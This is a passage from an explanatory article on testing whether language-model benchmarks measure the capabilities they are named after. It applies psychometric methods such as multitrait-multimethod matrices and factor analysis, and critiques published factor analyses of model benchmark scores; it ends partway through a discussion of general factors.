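# Validating AI capability constructs through correlations across models and benchmarks

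## How correlations can test a claim about a capability

Large language models are AI systems that learn from text and produce text. Researchers compare them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Many benchmarks are named after a general ability. For example, a set of school mathematics problems may be called a test of reasoning, and a set of questions about what the characters in a story believe may be called a test of "theory of mind". A high score on a reasoning benchmark does not by itself show that the benchmark measures reasoning, because the model may have met the questions in training or may be good at guessing which of four options a test-writer would make correct. Researchers also have no direct measure of a model's reasoning to compare with the score.

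Psychologists have long faced the same problem when studying anxiety and intelligence. They mainly addressed it by giving many people many tests and studying which scores correlate. Researchers now do this with language models instead of people.

### Constructs and what ties them down

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic statement of the method. It defines a construct as an attribute that the tester postulates and assumes is reflected in test performance. Reasoning and honesty are both constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers say it measures. It becomes a problem when there is no outside measure to check the test against. An employer who gives applicants a block-stacking test needs only criterion validity, meaning that the score predicts an outcome outside the test, such as factory output.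 Someone who wants to say what the test measures also needs construct validity.

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means no such relation.) The correlation itself needs no defence, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety does, because X might measure academic ambition instead. Other correlations help to decide between the two interpretations. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks and 0.68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire. It hardly correlates at all with social class or vocational aims, which is as important as the high correlations because it makes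 the ambition interpretation hard to defend.

Such a case depends on a theory of what anxiety goes with. Cronbach and Meehl call this theory a nomological network, meaning a set of laws, possibly only statistical ones, that link constructs to one another and to things people can observe. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network. When a predicted correlation fails to appear, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been a poor trial of either. The correlation alone is not enough to tell which. They also insist that validity comes in degrees, and they show how to bound it. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common. If a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition excludes knowledge, then at least 16% of the test's reliable variance reflects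 something other than creativity.

### Agreement, difference and shared format

Four years later, Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned the idea into a procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. The tester measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and puts all the correlations in one table. Tests of the same trait should rank the test-takers alike even when the methods differ (convergent validity), and tests of different traits should agree less than tests of the same trait (discriminant validity). Two tests can also agree merely because they share a format or a way of scoring (a method effect), which is why the procedure varies the method.

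The table has to pass four checks. First, correlations between two methods of measuring the same trait must be well above zero. Second, they must exceed the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method. Campbell and Fiske considered this requirement almost too obvious to state, but found that published tests often failed it. Third, these same-trait correlations should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Fourth, the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method the tester uses.

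In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated each other on several traits, including honesty, and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Peer ratings of honesty correlated 0.78 with peer ratings of "school drive" and 0.74 with peer ratings of courtesy, but only 0.12 with the word-association test's measure of honesty. The peer ratings mostly reflected a general impression of the child.

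A test of "social intelligence" failed in another way. Its subtests on memory, comprehension and vocabulary correlated 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but 0.31, 0.48 and 0.47 with the matching subtests of an ordinary mental-alertness test, so there was little sign of a separate social ability. Campbell and Fiske then treat comprehension and vocabulary as the traits and social content as the method, and the same correlations now show some validity for both traits. Whether something counts as a trait or a method therefore depends on what the tester set out to measure.

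Language-model benchmarks can share many methods, such as multiple choice, exact matching of the answer string, or a particular prompt template. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod scheme for language models that treats paraphrase, change of language and longer conversation as methods. The scheme covers properties such as political position and stability of opinion. It excludes arithmetic, formal logic and code, where changing one character can change the whole answer, so it is little help with most reasoning benchmarks.

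Discrimination is also harder to establish than convergence. Agreement between two very different methods is enough for a first case of convergence, but a tester can show discrimination only against the rival capabilities they included. For example, a reasoning benchmark that can be distinguished from a knowledge benchmark may still be indistinguishable from one that tests reading long instructions.

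### From a score matrix to factors

The analysis starts with a score matrix, a table with models as rows and benchmarks (or single test items) as columns. Two benchmarks correlate positively if models that score high on one also tend to score high on the other. The correlation describes differences between models and is not direct evidence of how any one model arrives at its answers. It also requires the models' scores to differ. Campbell and Fiske warn that a narrow range of test-takers depresses correlations, and a benchmark on which every model scores 98% has this problem.

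Factor analysis tries to explain a whole table of correlations by a few unobserved variables, the factors. With scores put on a common scale, the equation is

score = loading × factor + error

or, for many tests and several factors at once, **x** = **Λf** + **e**. The factor takes one value for each language model. The loading belongs to the test and gives the strength of its link to the factor. The error is whatever is specific to that test, including plain noise. If the errors are unrelated to each other and there is one factor, the correlation between any two tests is simply the product of their loadings.

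Take two reasoning tests, R1 and R2, and two knowledge tests, K1 and K2. Suppose that a single factor lies behind all four, with loadings of 0.9 for R1, 0.8 for R2, 0.9 for K1 and 0.8 for K2. The predicted correlations are then:

| | R1 | R2 | K1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R2 | 0.72 | | |
| K1 | 0.81 | 0.72 | |
| K2 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The two reasoning tests correlate at 0.72, but R1 correlates even more highly with K1, a knowledge test, and the correlations in this table can be explained without a reasoning factor. The 0.72 alone is therefore very weak evidence that the two tests measure a distinct reasoning ability.

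Now suppose that the reasoning pair correlates at 0.85 and everything else stays the same. The excess of 0.13 over the prediction is evidence for something specific to reasoning, but also for a shared format if, say, both reasoning tests are multiple choice and the knowledge tests are not. The excess is easy to underrate because the general factor already explains 81% of the variance in R1 and 64% in R2 (the loadings squared). The parts of the two scores that it doesn't explain must correlate at about 0.50 to add 0.13.

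In practice, a researcher has to estimate the loadings. If they are estimated from the same six correlations, the table with 0.85 in it has a second solution that fits just as well, with loadings of about 0.98 and 0.87 for the reasoning tests, 0.83 and 0.74 for the knowledge tests, and an unexplained excess of 0.11 in the knowledge pair instead of the reasoning pair. With only four tests, a researcher can detect that same-label pairs correlate more strongly than a single factor allows, but can't tell which pair has the excess. That requires more tests of each kind, preferably in more than one format.

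The test also requires enough models. With 30 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.85 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.71 to 0.93 (the usual 95% interval), a range that includes 0.72. With 100 models, the range shrinks to about 0.78 to 0.90. Independence is hard to achieve because many models on public leaderboards descend from the same few base models.

When all the tests in a set correlate positively, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold, and a factor on which all the tests load is a general factor. Here the general factor leaves 0.13 of the correlation between the two reasoning tests unexplained. A narrower factor for those two tests alone, with loadings of 0.36, would account for it. In a bifactor model, each item loads on the general factor and on one narrower factor.

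### Components, number of factors, and fit

Many studies of language models use principal components instead of factors. A principal component is a weighted sum of the scores, with weights chosen to capture as much variance as possible and no separate error term. *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* describes principal components as a way of compressing data and factors as a model of measurement, and adds that the two often give similar results in practice. The results are similar in the original four-test table, where the first component has loadings of about 0.92 and 0.86 and the factor has loadings of 0.9 and 0.8. The component accounts for 79% of the variance, compared with 72.5% for the factor, because it includes variance specific to individual tests. The 79% is therefore not the share of variance explained by one ability.

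The next step is to decide how many factors to keep, which *Risky Business*, a paper on factor analysis of survey data, calls the most important decision in the procedure. Each candidate factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much variance it captures, with 1 equal to the variance of a single test. An old rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis is stricter. It generates many random datasets of the same shape and keeps only factors whose eigenvalues are larger than those from the random data. In a study of an Arabic personality questionnaire, *Translation, Content Validity, and Psychometric Evaluation of the Personality Inventory for DSM-5*, the fifth factor had an eigenvalue of 1.09, enough to pass the old rule. The random data produced 1.33, so parallel analysis kept only four factors. The researchers fitted five anyway because their theory predicted five.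 This practice is fairly common, so it is worth checking how any reported number of factors was chosen.

After fitting the factor model, researchers check how well it reproduces the observed correlations. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much the model improves on a baseline in which no tests correlate; 1 is best, and the usual target is above 0.95. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit, adjusted for the model's complexity; 0 is best, and the usual target is below about 0.06.

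Good fit does not establish that the tested skills have a common cause. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, points out that direct influences among the skills, or a shared method, can produce much the same correlations. Campbell and Fiske discussed an example from a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge with verbal and pictorial items. One analyst had attributed 61% of the systematic variance to a general factor, a little over 21% to the form of the items and a little over 11% to their content. The general factor might equally have been competence gained in workshops, conscientiousness, or skill at multiple-choice tests. Campbell and Fiske called it "uninterpretable" without more varied methods and less closely related traits. A general factor among language models calls for the same caution, since it might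 reflect other causes, most obviously model size and training data.

Item response theory (IRT) applies similar thinking to single questions. It predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly from the model's ability and the question's difficulty, both on one scale. In a common version, the probability of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is ability, b is difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a = 1, a model one unit stronger has a 73% chance. A right answer to a hard question therefore gives different evidence about ability than a right answer to an easy one, and researchers can place models on one scale even when the models answered different, partly overlapping sets of questions. The basic version assumes a single ability, so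 it does not by itself test whether there is only one.

### Constructs that cause their indicators, and composites

All of this assumes that the construct causes the scores, which isn't true of every useful measure. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* (Avila, Stinson and colleagues, 2015) contrasts melancholia with life stress. Melancholia causes low mood, tiredness and bad sleep, so these should correlate, and dropping one of them from the questionnaire does little harm. Job loss, divorce and a death in the family add up to life stress, but they need not correlate with each other.

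The APGAR score for newborn babies is the standard medical example of a composite, a score defined by its parts. A doctor or midwife gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, and adds them up. Removing one of the five would change what the score means, but the total is useful whether or not they correlate. Correlations between the parts are therefore not evidence for or against a composite. Factor analysis is the wrong way to check one, and so is item response theory, according to *Statistical considerations in a systematic review of proxy measures of clinical behaviour*.

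One weakness of composites, Avila and colleagues note, is that a high value on one part can cancel low values on the others, so that two quite different cases get the same total. Some methodologists would abandon such measures because they see no stable meaning or internal coherence in them; *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* defends them as summaries made for a purpose. Developers of language model benchmarks therefore need to say whether they are measuring a composite or a single ability. A weak correlation between skills is evidence against "agentic ability" if the term means one ability that shows up in all of them, but not if it is shorthand for a set of skills that a job requires.

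### What benchmark authors do in practice

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. Twenty-nine experts coded the papers for what each set out to measure, how, and with what justification. Reasoning was the most common target, at 18.5%. The papers for 61.2% of the benchmarks described their target as having several parts, so the question of composites applies to most benchmarks in the review.

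Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring. About half of the definitions were for contested concepts such as harmlessness. The review's text reports 47.8%, while the counts in its codebook (225 contested, 203 agreed) put the share slightly above half. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity. About a third (35.2%) compared their results with those from other benchmarks of similar phenomena, which is the least that convergent validity requires. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

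The review also found that 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, and 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks. This overlap can produce method effects, because scores on two tests that share a scoring rule and some questions will tend to correlate, whatever the tests are meant to measure. The percentages are approximate, since agreement between two reviewers who read the same paper averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even a good deal of miscoding, however, would not change the broad pattern.

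Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a well-known benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems that its makers present as a probe of informal reasoning. The reviewers accept it as a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but note that models do markedly worse on fresh questions of the same kind, probably because the originals have leaked into training data. They want the step from "math problems" to "logical reasoning" spelled out. A benchmark's author can argue for that step in words, but can also test it against other benchmarks, as a September 2026 study did with 56 of them.

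### Three views of what would count as proof

How much such a test could prove depends on which account of validity one accepts. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three from the philosophy of psychology.

The causal account is the most demanding. The psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed it in 2004, and it holds that a test measures reasoning only if reasoning exists in the test-taker and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Proving this for a language model would mean finding the internal mechanism for reasoning and showing that it causes the model's answers. Freiesleben thinks research on the internal workings of models is some way from this, since it has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things like addition or a particular landmark.

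In the inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, researchers validate an interpretation or use of the scores. They need a well-supported argument from the score to the conclusion someone wants to draw, which may also consider the consequences of using the test. They don't have to ask whether reasoning "really exists" in a model. Freiesleben objects that this account gives little help in defining reasoning, which is a large part of the work when the term is so loose.

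The third account is Cronbach and Meehl's own. The researcher specifies the network first, then checks whether the scores correlate as the network implies. Coherence between theory and data counts as proof, but always relative to that network. Freiesleben prefers this account. He proposes specifying the narrow tasks that make up the capability and its relations to other capabilities, building and checking a benchmark for each task, computing the correlations across models, and then resolving any conflicts. As a starting network he suggests the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, in which reasoning is one of several broad abilities under a general factor. Reasoning scores should then correlate with working-memory scores and be roughly independent of emotional-intelligence scores.

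Requiring near-zero correlations between tests of different constructs seems too strict for language models. Campbell and Fiske thought that in practice one could hope only for relative validity, meaning that tests of the same construct correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of other constructs. If larger models are better at almost everything, hardly any pair of benchmarks will look independent, and only the relative standard can separate good tests from bad. It is also an open question whether a map of human abilities fits AI systems, whose design and training differ greatly from human development. Freiesleben grants this but defends using the human map because readers will take "reasoning" in its human sense anyway.

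Borsboom's side objects that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben replies that if real causes exist, they will produce systematic correlations, so coherence is at least a necessary condition. This seems right if the models differ enough for the correlations to show. He adds that coherence partly supports the human vocabulary even if no such causes exist. This is harder to accept, because a network that predicts mostly positive correlations will cohere with any data in which some models are generally better than others. The predictions that could count against a construct are those about differences between correlations, such as 0.85 against 0.72 in the four-test example.

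When theory and data conflict, Freiesleben would suspect the benchmarks first, because the field is young and its validation practices are poor. Cronbach and Meehl would let the researcher revise the theory instead, provided the revised version is tested on new data. Researchers can easily run another fifty tests on the same language model, which no human volunteer would sit through, but it is much harder to find another fifty models that are independent of those already in the analysis.

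## Three factors in 29 early language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reported the first factor analysis of language models, covering 29 of them. The scores came from HELM, a suite of tests introduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang and colleagues, 2022). All 29 models are weak by today's standards. They were released between 2020 and early 2023 and had between 0.41 billion and 530 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training.

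Burnell and colleagues kept 27 of HELM's 34 tasks. They dropped tasks with too many missing scores, tasks with no clear cognitive basis (such as filling gaps in a data table), and one of two near-identical question-answering tasks. Burnell, a cognitive scientist, then labelled each remaining task with the main ability it seemed to require, to help interpret any factors that emerged.

Scores on most pairs of tasks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.56. Correlations were generally highest between tasks with the same label. The researchers chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which stops adding factors when another would improve the fit too little to justify the added complexity. This method gave three factors, although a plot of the eigenvalues was also consistent with four.

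A researcher can mix the three factors together and adjust the loadings to match in infinitely many ways that fit the scores equally well, so the fit alone can't determine what the factors are. Researchers usually "rotate" the solution until each test loads, as far as possible, on a single factor. Burnell and colleagues used an oblique rotation, which allows the factors to correlate, and got very similar results with a rotation that keeps them uncorrelated. The three factors together explained 82% of the variance in the scores.

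### What loaded on each factor

Burnell and colleagues interpreted the factors as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These are some of the loadings:

| Task | What the model has to do | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XSUM | summarise a BBC article | 0.91 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| NarrativeQA | answer questions about a book or film script | 0.86 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
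| TwitterAAE | predict the text of tweets | −0.09 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| The Pile | predict varied English text | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| GSM8K | solve grade-school mathematics problems | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| MATH | solve harder mathematics problems | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| BBQ | answer questions that invite social stereotypes | −0.02 | −0.06 | 1.01 |
| CivilComments | recognise toxic comments | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
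| bAbI | draw deductions from short stories | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Dyck | close nested brackets correctly | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

(A loading can slightly exceed 1 when factors correlate, because it is then a weight in an equation and no longer a correlation.)

The comprehension factor is broader than its name, because it includes not only summarization and questions about a given passage but also WikiFact, a test of recalled facts, which has a loading of 0.82. The language modelling factor is the most sharply separated, with only four tasks loading strongly on it. All four use the probabilities that the model gives to text. Three measure how well it predicts a text, and the fourth, a grammar test, compares the probabilities of two sentences. Most of the other tasks ask for an answer, so some of this factor could be a method effect.

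Comprehension correlated 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. The correlation between language modelling and reasoning was only 0.22, with a 95% interval that includes zero. Larger models tended to score higher on all three factors, with the logarithm of model size correlating 0.70 with comprehension, 0.51 with reasoning and 0.49 with language modelling. Burnell and colleagues conclude that size matters most for comprehension, but 29 models are too few to be confident of that because the intervals overlap widely (0.46 to 0.85 for comprehension, 0.19 to 0.73 for reasoning).

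Instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions and answer questions, correlated 0.44 with reasoning but −0.50 with language modelling. Burnell and colleagues find the negative correlation logical, since the extra training moves a model away from predicting text, which it was originally trained to do. A single ability could hardly produce correlations with opposite signs, so the models probably did differ in more than one ability.

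### How strong the case for reasoning was

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, classes the study of 29 models as exploratory, meaning that the analysis estimates every loading freely and the researchers then interpret the resulting factors. In a confirmatory analysis, they would have specified beforehand which tasks load on which factor, and the data could have contradicted them. Because the study wasn't designed as a confirmatory test, the third factor doesn't confirm that language models have a reasoning ability and that the reasoning tests measure it.

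The fit was also poor, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26, far from even the more lenient thresholds that Kearns gives (at least 0.90 and at most 0.10). Burnell and colleagues attribute this to the small sample, which is partly fair, because these indices tend to understate fit when there are few cases per variable. But the small sample also makes the loadings uncertain. The analysis estimated 81 loadings from 351 correlations, and with 29 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value from about 0.24 to 0.77.

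The models were not independent, either. Nine came from OpenAI, eight from Cohere and four from AI21 Labs, mostly different sizes or versions of the same series. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, so it is unclear what population such a sample represents.

A more specific problem is that two models dominate the reasoning factor. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002 have reasoning scores of 3.58 and 3.11. The next highest score is 1.04, and 23 of the 29 models score between −0.60 and −0.01. The two OpenAI models account for about 78% of the variance in these scores. The same gap appears in the raw results from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, where text-davinci-002 answered 89.5% of the BBQ questions correctly. The next two models scored 48.4% and 44.9%, and no other model passed 40%. Each question has three options, so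 guessing gives 33%.

Two outliers can create a high correlation on their own. Suppose two tests are uncorrelated across 27 models, and two further models lead on both by eight times the standard deviation of the rest. The correlation across all 29 is then about 0.8. In the published reasoning scores, the top two models lead by slightly more than eight standard deviations. The reasoning cluster may therefore mostly reflect two closely related models being good at many difficult things. Burnell and colleagues point out how far ahead the two are, and suggest that this is because they were the largest models with instruction tuning and training on human feedback. They don't report how the factors change without these two models. Leaving them out of the published scores does reduce the correlation between instruction tuning and reasoning to about 0.2.

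The individual correlations show convergence without much discrimination. GSM8K correlated 0.96 with MATH, another mathematics test, but also 0.97 with BBQ, a test of social bias. It correlated 0.89 with CivilComments, slightly more than with either of HELM's two synthetic reasoning tasks (0.87 and 0.83). These correlations would not meet Campbell and Fiske's criteria for a separate reasoning trait.

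Some tasks that ought to measure reasoning loaded weakly on the factor. The two that Burnell and colleagues had labelled deductive, bAbI and Dyck, loaded at 0.40 and 0.28. They suggest that the factor may mainly represent complex inductive reasoning. That is hard to reconcile with the high loadings of GSM8K and MATH, because the answer to a mathematics problem follows deductively from what the problem states.

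BBQ's loading of about 1 has a better explanation. Alicia Parrish and colleagues introduced the test in *BBQ* (2021). Its questions are about people from different social groups. When the context is ambiguous, the right answer is always "unknown"; otherwise, the text gives the answer. Burnell had labelled the task inductive reasoning, and the paper suggests that a model must work out the answer "in the moment" without falling back on stored associations. This is plausible, and Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) later found a correlation of 0.85 between BBQ and general reasoning across 100 other models. So BBQ's usual label may be wrong, rather than the name of the factor.

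A model can get many BBQ answers right without reasoning. Parrish and colleagues found that RoBERTa-Base did much worse than the other models when the text settled the answer, but better than them on most categories of ambiguous question. It tended to choose "unknown" whatever the context.

### What the Bayesian re-analysis repairs

To address the concern about sample size, Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Bayesian factor analysis, which combines the data with prior assumptions about the loadings and doesn't rely on approximations that hold only in large samples. Their version also estimates the number of factors as part of the model and assigns each task to at most one factor. It again found three factors, with much the same tasks on each.

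This addresses the concern that the three factors were an accident of the Hull method or of one estimation technique, but it does less to remedy the small sample. Burnell and colleagues support the method by citing McNeish (2016), *On Using Bayesian Methods to Address Small Sample Problems*. McNeish does say that Bayesian methods are better equipped for small samples, but warns that the estimates are highly sensitive to the prior assumptions and can be worse than conventional ones. *Bayesian Versus Frequentist Estimation for Structural Equation Models in Small Sample Contexts*, a review of simulation studies, reached a similar conclusion about a broader class of models that includes factor analysis. It found that Bayesian estimates with vague default priors were often more biased than conventional ones.

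The second analysis used a different estimator but the same 29 models, with the same family relationships and the same two outliers, so its agreement with the first is not a replication. Allowing each task at most one factor also makes the result look tidier than it is. bAbI, which loaded almost evenly on all three factors in the first analysis, loads only on comprehension in the second, at 0.69. Dyck also loads on comprehension, and a test built from the law school admission exam, which Burnell had labelled fluid reasoning, loads on no factor.

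### How a factor gets its name

Factor analysis produces unnamed columns of loadings, and the researcher names each factor by deciding what the tasks with the highest loadings have in common. In the Bayesian results, nine tasks belong to the reasoning factor, and HELM classifies five of them as reasoning. The other four are BBQ, CivilComments, MMLU (a collection of exams) and TruthfulQA (a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions). Three other tasks that HELM classifies as reasoning don't belong to the factor. "Reasoning" is a reasonable guess at what the nine tasks share, but other names fit about as well.

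One alternative name for the reasoning factor is "instruction following", given which two models scored highest on it. Another is "difficulty", because most models of the time did little better than guess on several of these tasks. The three names imply different results. If the factor is reasoning, new deduction problems should load on it whatever their format, and a very hard reading test that needs little inference should not. If it is difficulty, the hard reading test should load on it too. If it is instruction following, tuning a base model to follow instructions should raise its scores on BBQ and toxicity as well as mathematics, even when the tuning data contains no reasoning problems.

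Testing these predictions requires new tasks or new models, because the loadings that suggested a factor's name can't also be independent evidence for it. Burnell and colleagues say that interpreting factors is "somewhat subjective" and that their interpretations need further confirmation. Papers that cite the work tend to omit such caveats. One later paper lists the three factors as linguistic understanding, reasoning and memorisation, although memorisation was not one of them.

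### Eight factors in 60 models

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger analysis of 60 instruction-tuned models from 24 families on 44 tasks and found eight factors, compared with the three Burnell and colleagues had found. They chose the number using the old rule of keeping factors with eigenvalues above 1, combined with a requirement that the factors together explain 85% of the variance. A stricter method, such as parallel analysis, might have kept fewer.

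Language models proposed names for the factors based on task descriptions and a prompt that told them to treat the factors as skills. The researchers then refined the names. Differently worded prompts led to the same interpretations, so the naming is repeatable, but the names can still be wrong about what the factors are.

One of the eight factors is called graduate-level reasoning, but it differs from the 2023 reasoning factor. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has the highest loading at 0.68, followed by a synthetic reasoning task and TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, both at 0.42. The Advanced Reasoning Benchmark has a loading of −0.33, so models that rank high on the factor tend to do worse on it. MATH loads on a factor for precision and fidelity, together with a summarisation task. GSM8K is split between that factor and one for specialised knowledge, and BBQ loads on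 a factor for entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and bias. The tasks that were almost interchangeable in the HELM data, where two models scored far above the rest, load on different factors in this sample, which has no such gap.

The ranking of models on this factor is also strange. The top two are Claude 3.5 Haiku and Pythia-Chat-7B, a small open model that ranks ahead of much larger ones. Maimon and colleagues attribute this to training on scientific papers and science questions. If they are right, "familiarity with scientific text" would be at least as good a name for the factor.

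They did much more than Burnell and colleagues to check that their factors were stable. Five times, they removed a random 30% of the models, and each time the new factors were at an angle of less than 14 degrees to the originals (they treat anything up to 25 degrees as strong similarity). Removing any single task shifted the factors by at most 2.4 degrees. The tasks within each factor also agreed well with one another, but this is less impressive because the researchers had selected those tasks for their high loadings.

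Finding the same factors after randomly removing models rules out some kinds of accident, but a confounder can also produce stable factors. Random removal usually leaves close relatives of the removed models in the data, and it doesn't change which tasks share a format. Maimon and colleagues report in an appendix that the main tasks on most of their factors share an output format. Classification tasks are concentrated on three factors and text-generation tasks on three others. This is the method effect that Campbell and Fiske warned about, and it weakens the paper's main claim that the factors reflect what tasks demand of a model rather than their surface form.

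Maimon and colleagues also compared their factors with evidence from outside the score matrix, using Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. For the 13 models in both datasets, the average of the eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ranking. A plain average of the task scores had a higher correlation, about 0.86. The reasoning factor was only weakly related to the votes, which Maimon and colleagues attributed to voters rewarding fluency and confidence over careful reasoning. That may be true, but agreement with the votes can't support a factor's name if disagreement is blamed on the voters.

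We can't tell from the eight factors whether one broad ability underlies them all, because Maimon and colleagues used a rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated. This rotation spreads any general factor across the others, which makes it hard to see.

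## One general factor in 591 models, and what could produce it

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, published two years before the eight-factor study, Ilić and Gignac (2024) looked directly for a single broad ability in a far larger sample. They downloaded benchmark scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. Many were close copies of one another, so the researchers removed some with a clustering program, then treated any two models with similar names and the same number of parameters as duplicates, which left 591. Less strict filtering, which left 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results. The filter is better at removing copies than related models, because two developers can adapt the same base model and give the results quite different names.

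Ilić and Gignac grouped twelve tests under four abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory: fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. Nine of the tests came from MMLU. Eleven were multiple choice, and only GSM8K required the model to write its own answer. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73.

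### The predicted structure and the one that fitted

The researchers had predicted four group factors with a general factor above them. That model failed because its best solution gave two of the four factors a negative residual variance, which is impossible. Parallel analysis then indicated one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly (0.81 on an index similar to the CFI, against a target of 0.95), and a two-factor model fitted only slightly better.

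They settled on a bifactor model in which all twelve tests load on a general factor and the reading and knowledge tests also share a narrower one. They also allowed three pairs of tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained, including one pair suggested by the fitting software. The model's CFI was 0.984. Its RMSEA of 0.089 exceeded their limit of 0.08, but they accepted it because another index was very good. The loadings on the general factor averaged 0.81, and their squares sum to 7.87, so the general factor explains 65.6% of the variance in the twelve tests.

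Ilić and Gignac chose this model after seeing the first ones fail on the same data, so its good fit is weak evidence for its details. The strong general factor is better supported, since the simpler analyses also indicated it.

The reasoning tests did not form a clear group. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short scene, correlated 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two reasoning tests, but between 0.79 and 0.95 with every reading and knowledge test. The lowest correlation in the table, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics exam, one classified as reasoning and the other as quantitative knowledge. The group-level predictions of Freiesleben's proposed network mostly failed here. The tests may be at fault, since Ilić and Gignac concede that none of them was a good measure of fluid reasoning, which psychologists usually test with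 abstract visual patterns.

### Comparison with people, and the role of size

Batteries of human ability tests usually show average correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 and a general factor that explains 40 to 50% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac offer two reasons why the figures for models are higher, but argue that neither is enough to explain the difference. First, measurement error lowers correlations, and the model tests had little of it. Their median reliability (how consistently a test's questions rank the test-takers, with 1 as perfect) was 0.97, while Ilić and Gignac think 0.75 to 0.80 is realistic for human subtests. Second, the model battery was narrow and entirely verbal, and verbal subtests correlate 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

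Together, the two reasons explain most of the gap between the human and model figures. Correcting the human verbal figure for a reliability of 0.75 to 0.80 raises it to between 0.69 and 0.80. The same correction would raise the models' 0.73 to about 0.8, so the remaining gap is small. The shared multiple-choice format could account for some of it.

Larger models tended to have higher general scores, with a correlation of 0.54 between score and number of parameters across 577 models. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off until 20 billion and improved slowly from 30 to 80 billion. For the narrower reading and knowledge factor, the correlation was only 0.11. Half the models had about 7 billion parameters or fewer, so these results mostly describe small, freely available models. The researchers had no usable data on how much text each model was trained on. Larger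 models tend to be trained on more text, which may explain part of the correlation between size and score.

### Achievement or intelligence

People in AI usually take "artificial general intelligence" to mean a level of ability, roughly that of a human. Gignac argued in earlier work that it should mean a pattern of correlations, which can exist at any level of ability. By that definition, a group of weak models could show general intelligence, and the 591 models come close to doing so.

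Ilić and Gignac still avoid the term and use "artificial general ability" instead, partly because the tests included nothing spatial and partly because an intelligence test has to pose problems that are new to the test-taker. A language model has trained on a vast amount of text and may have met thousands of similar questions, in which case a high score is closer to what psychologists call achievement, or learned expertise. They cite a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman issued after IBM's Watson program won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Experts would write a new battery of IQ tests, and in the harder version the machine would get no new data or algorithms for taking them. Ilić and Gignac think language models may partly meet that standard, because developers are supposed to keep benchmarks out of the training data, but that the models often generalise poorly.

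The study of 591 models leaves open whether the models show intelligence or achievement. Krakauer (2026) writes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the study concluded they show achievement, which is a firmer claim than any the study makes. The correlations could not have settled the question, because a model that had simply been trained on more text would also tend to do better on all twelve tests.

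### Three ways to get the same correlations

Krakauer separates two claims that people often conflate when they use the phrase "general factor". The statistical claim is that the tests correlate and one dimension summarises most of the correlation. The causal claim is that a single capacity makes them correlate. Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether the statistical claim supports the causal one. To see why the argument is hard to settle, suppose that four tests all correlate with one another at exactly two thirds.

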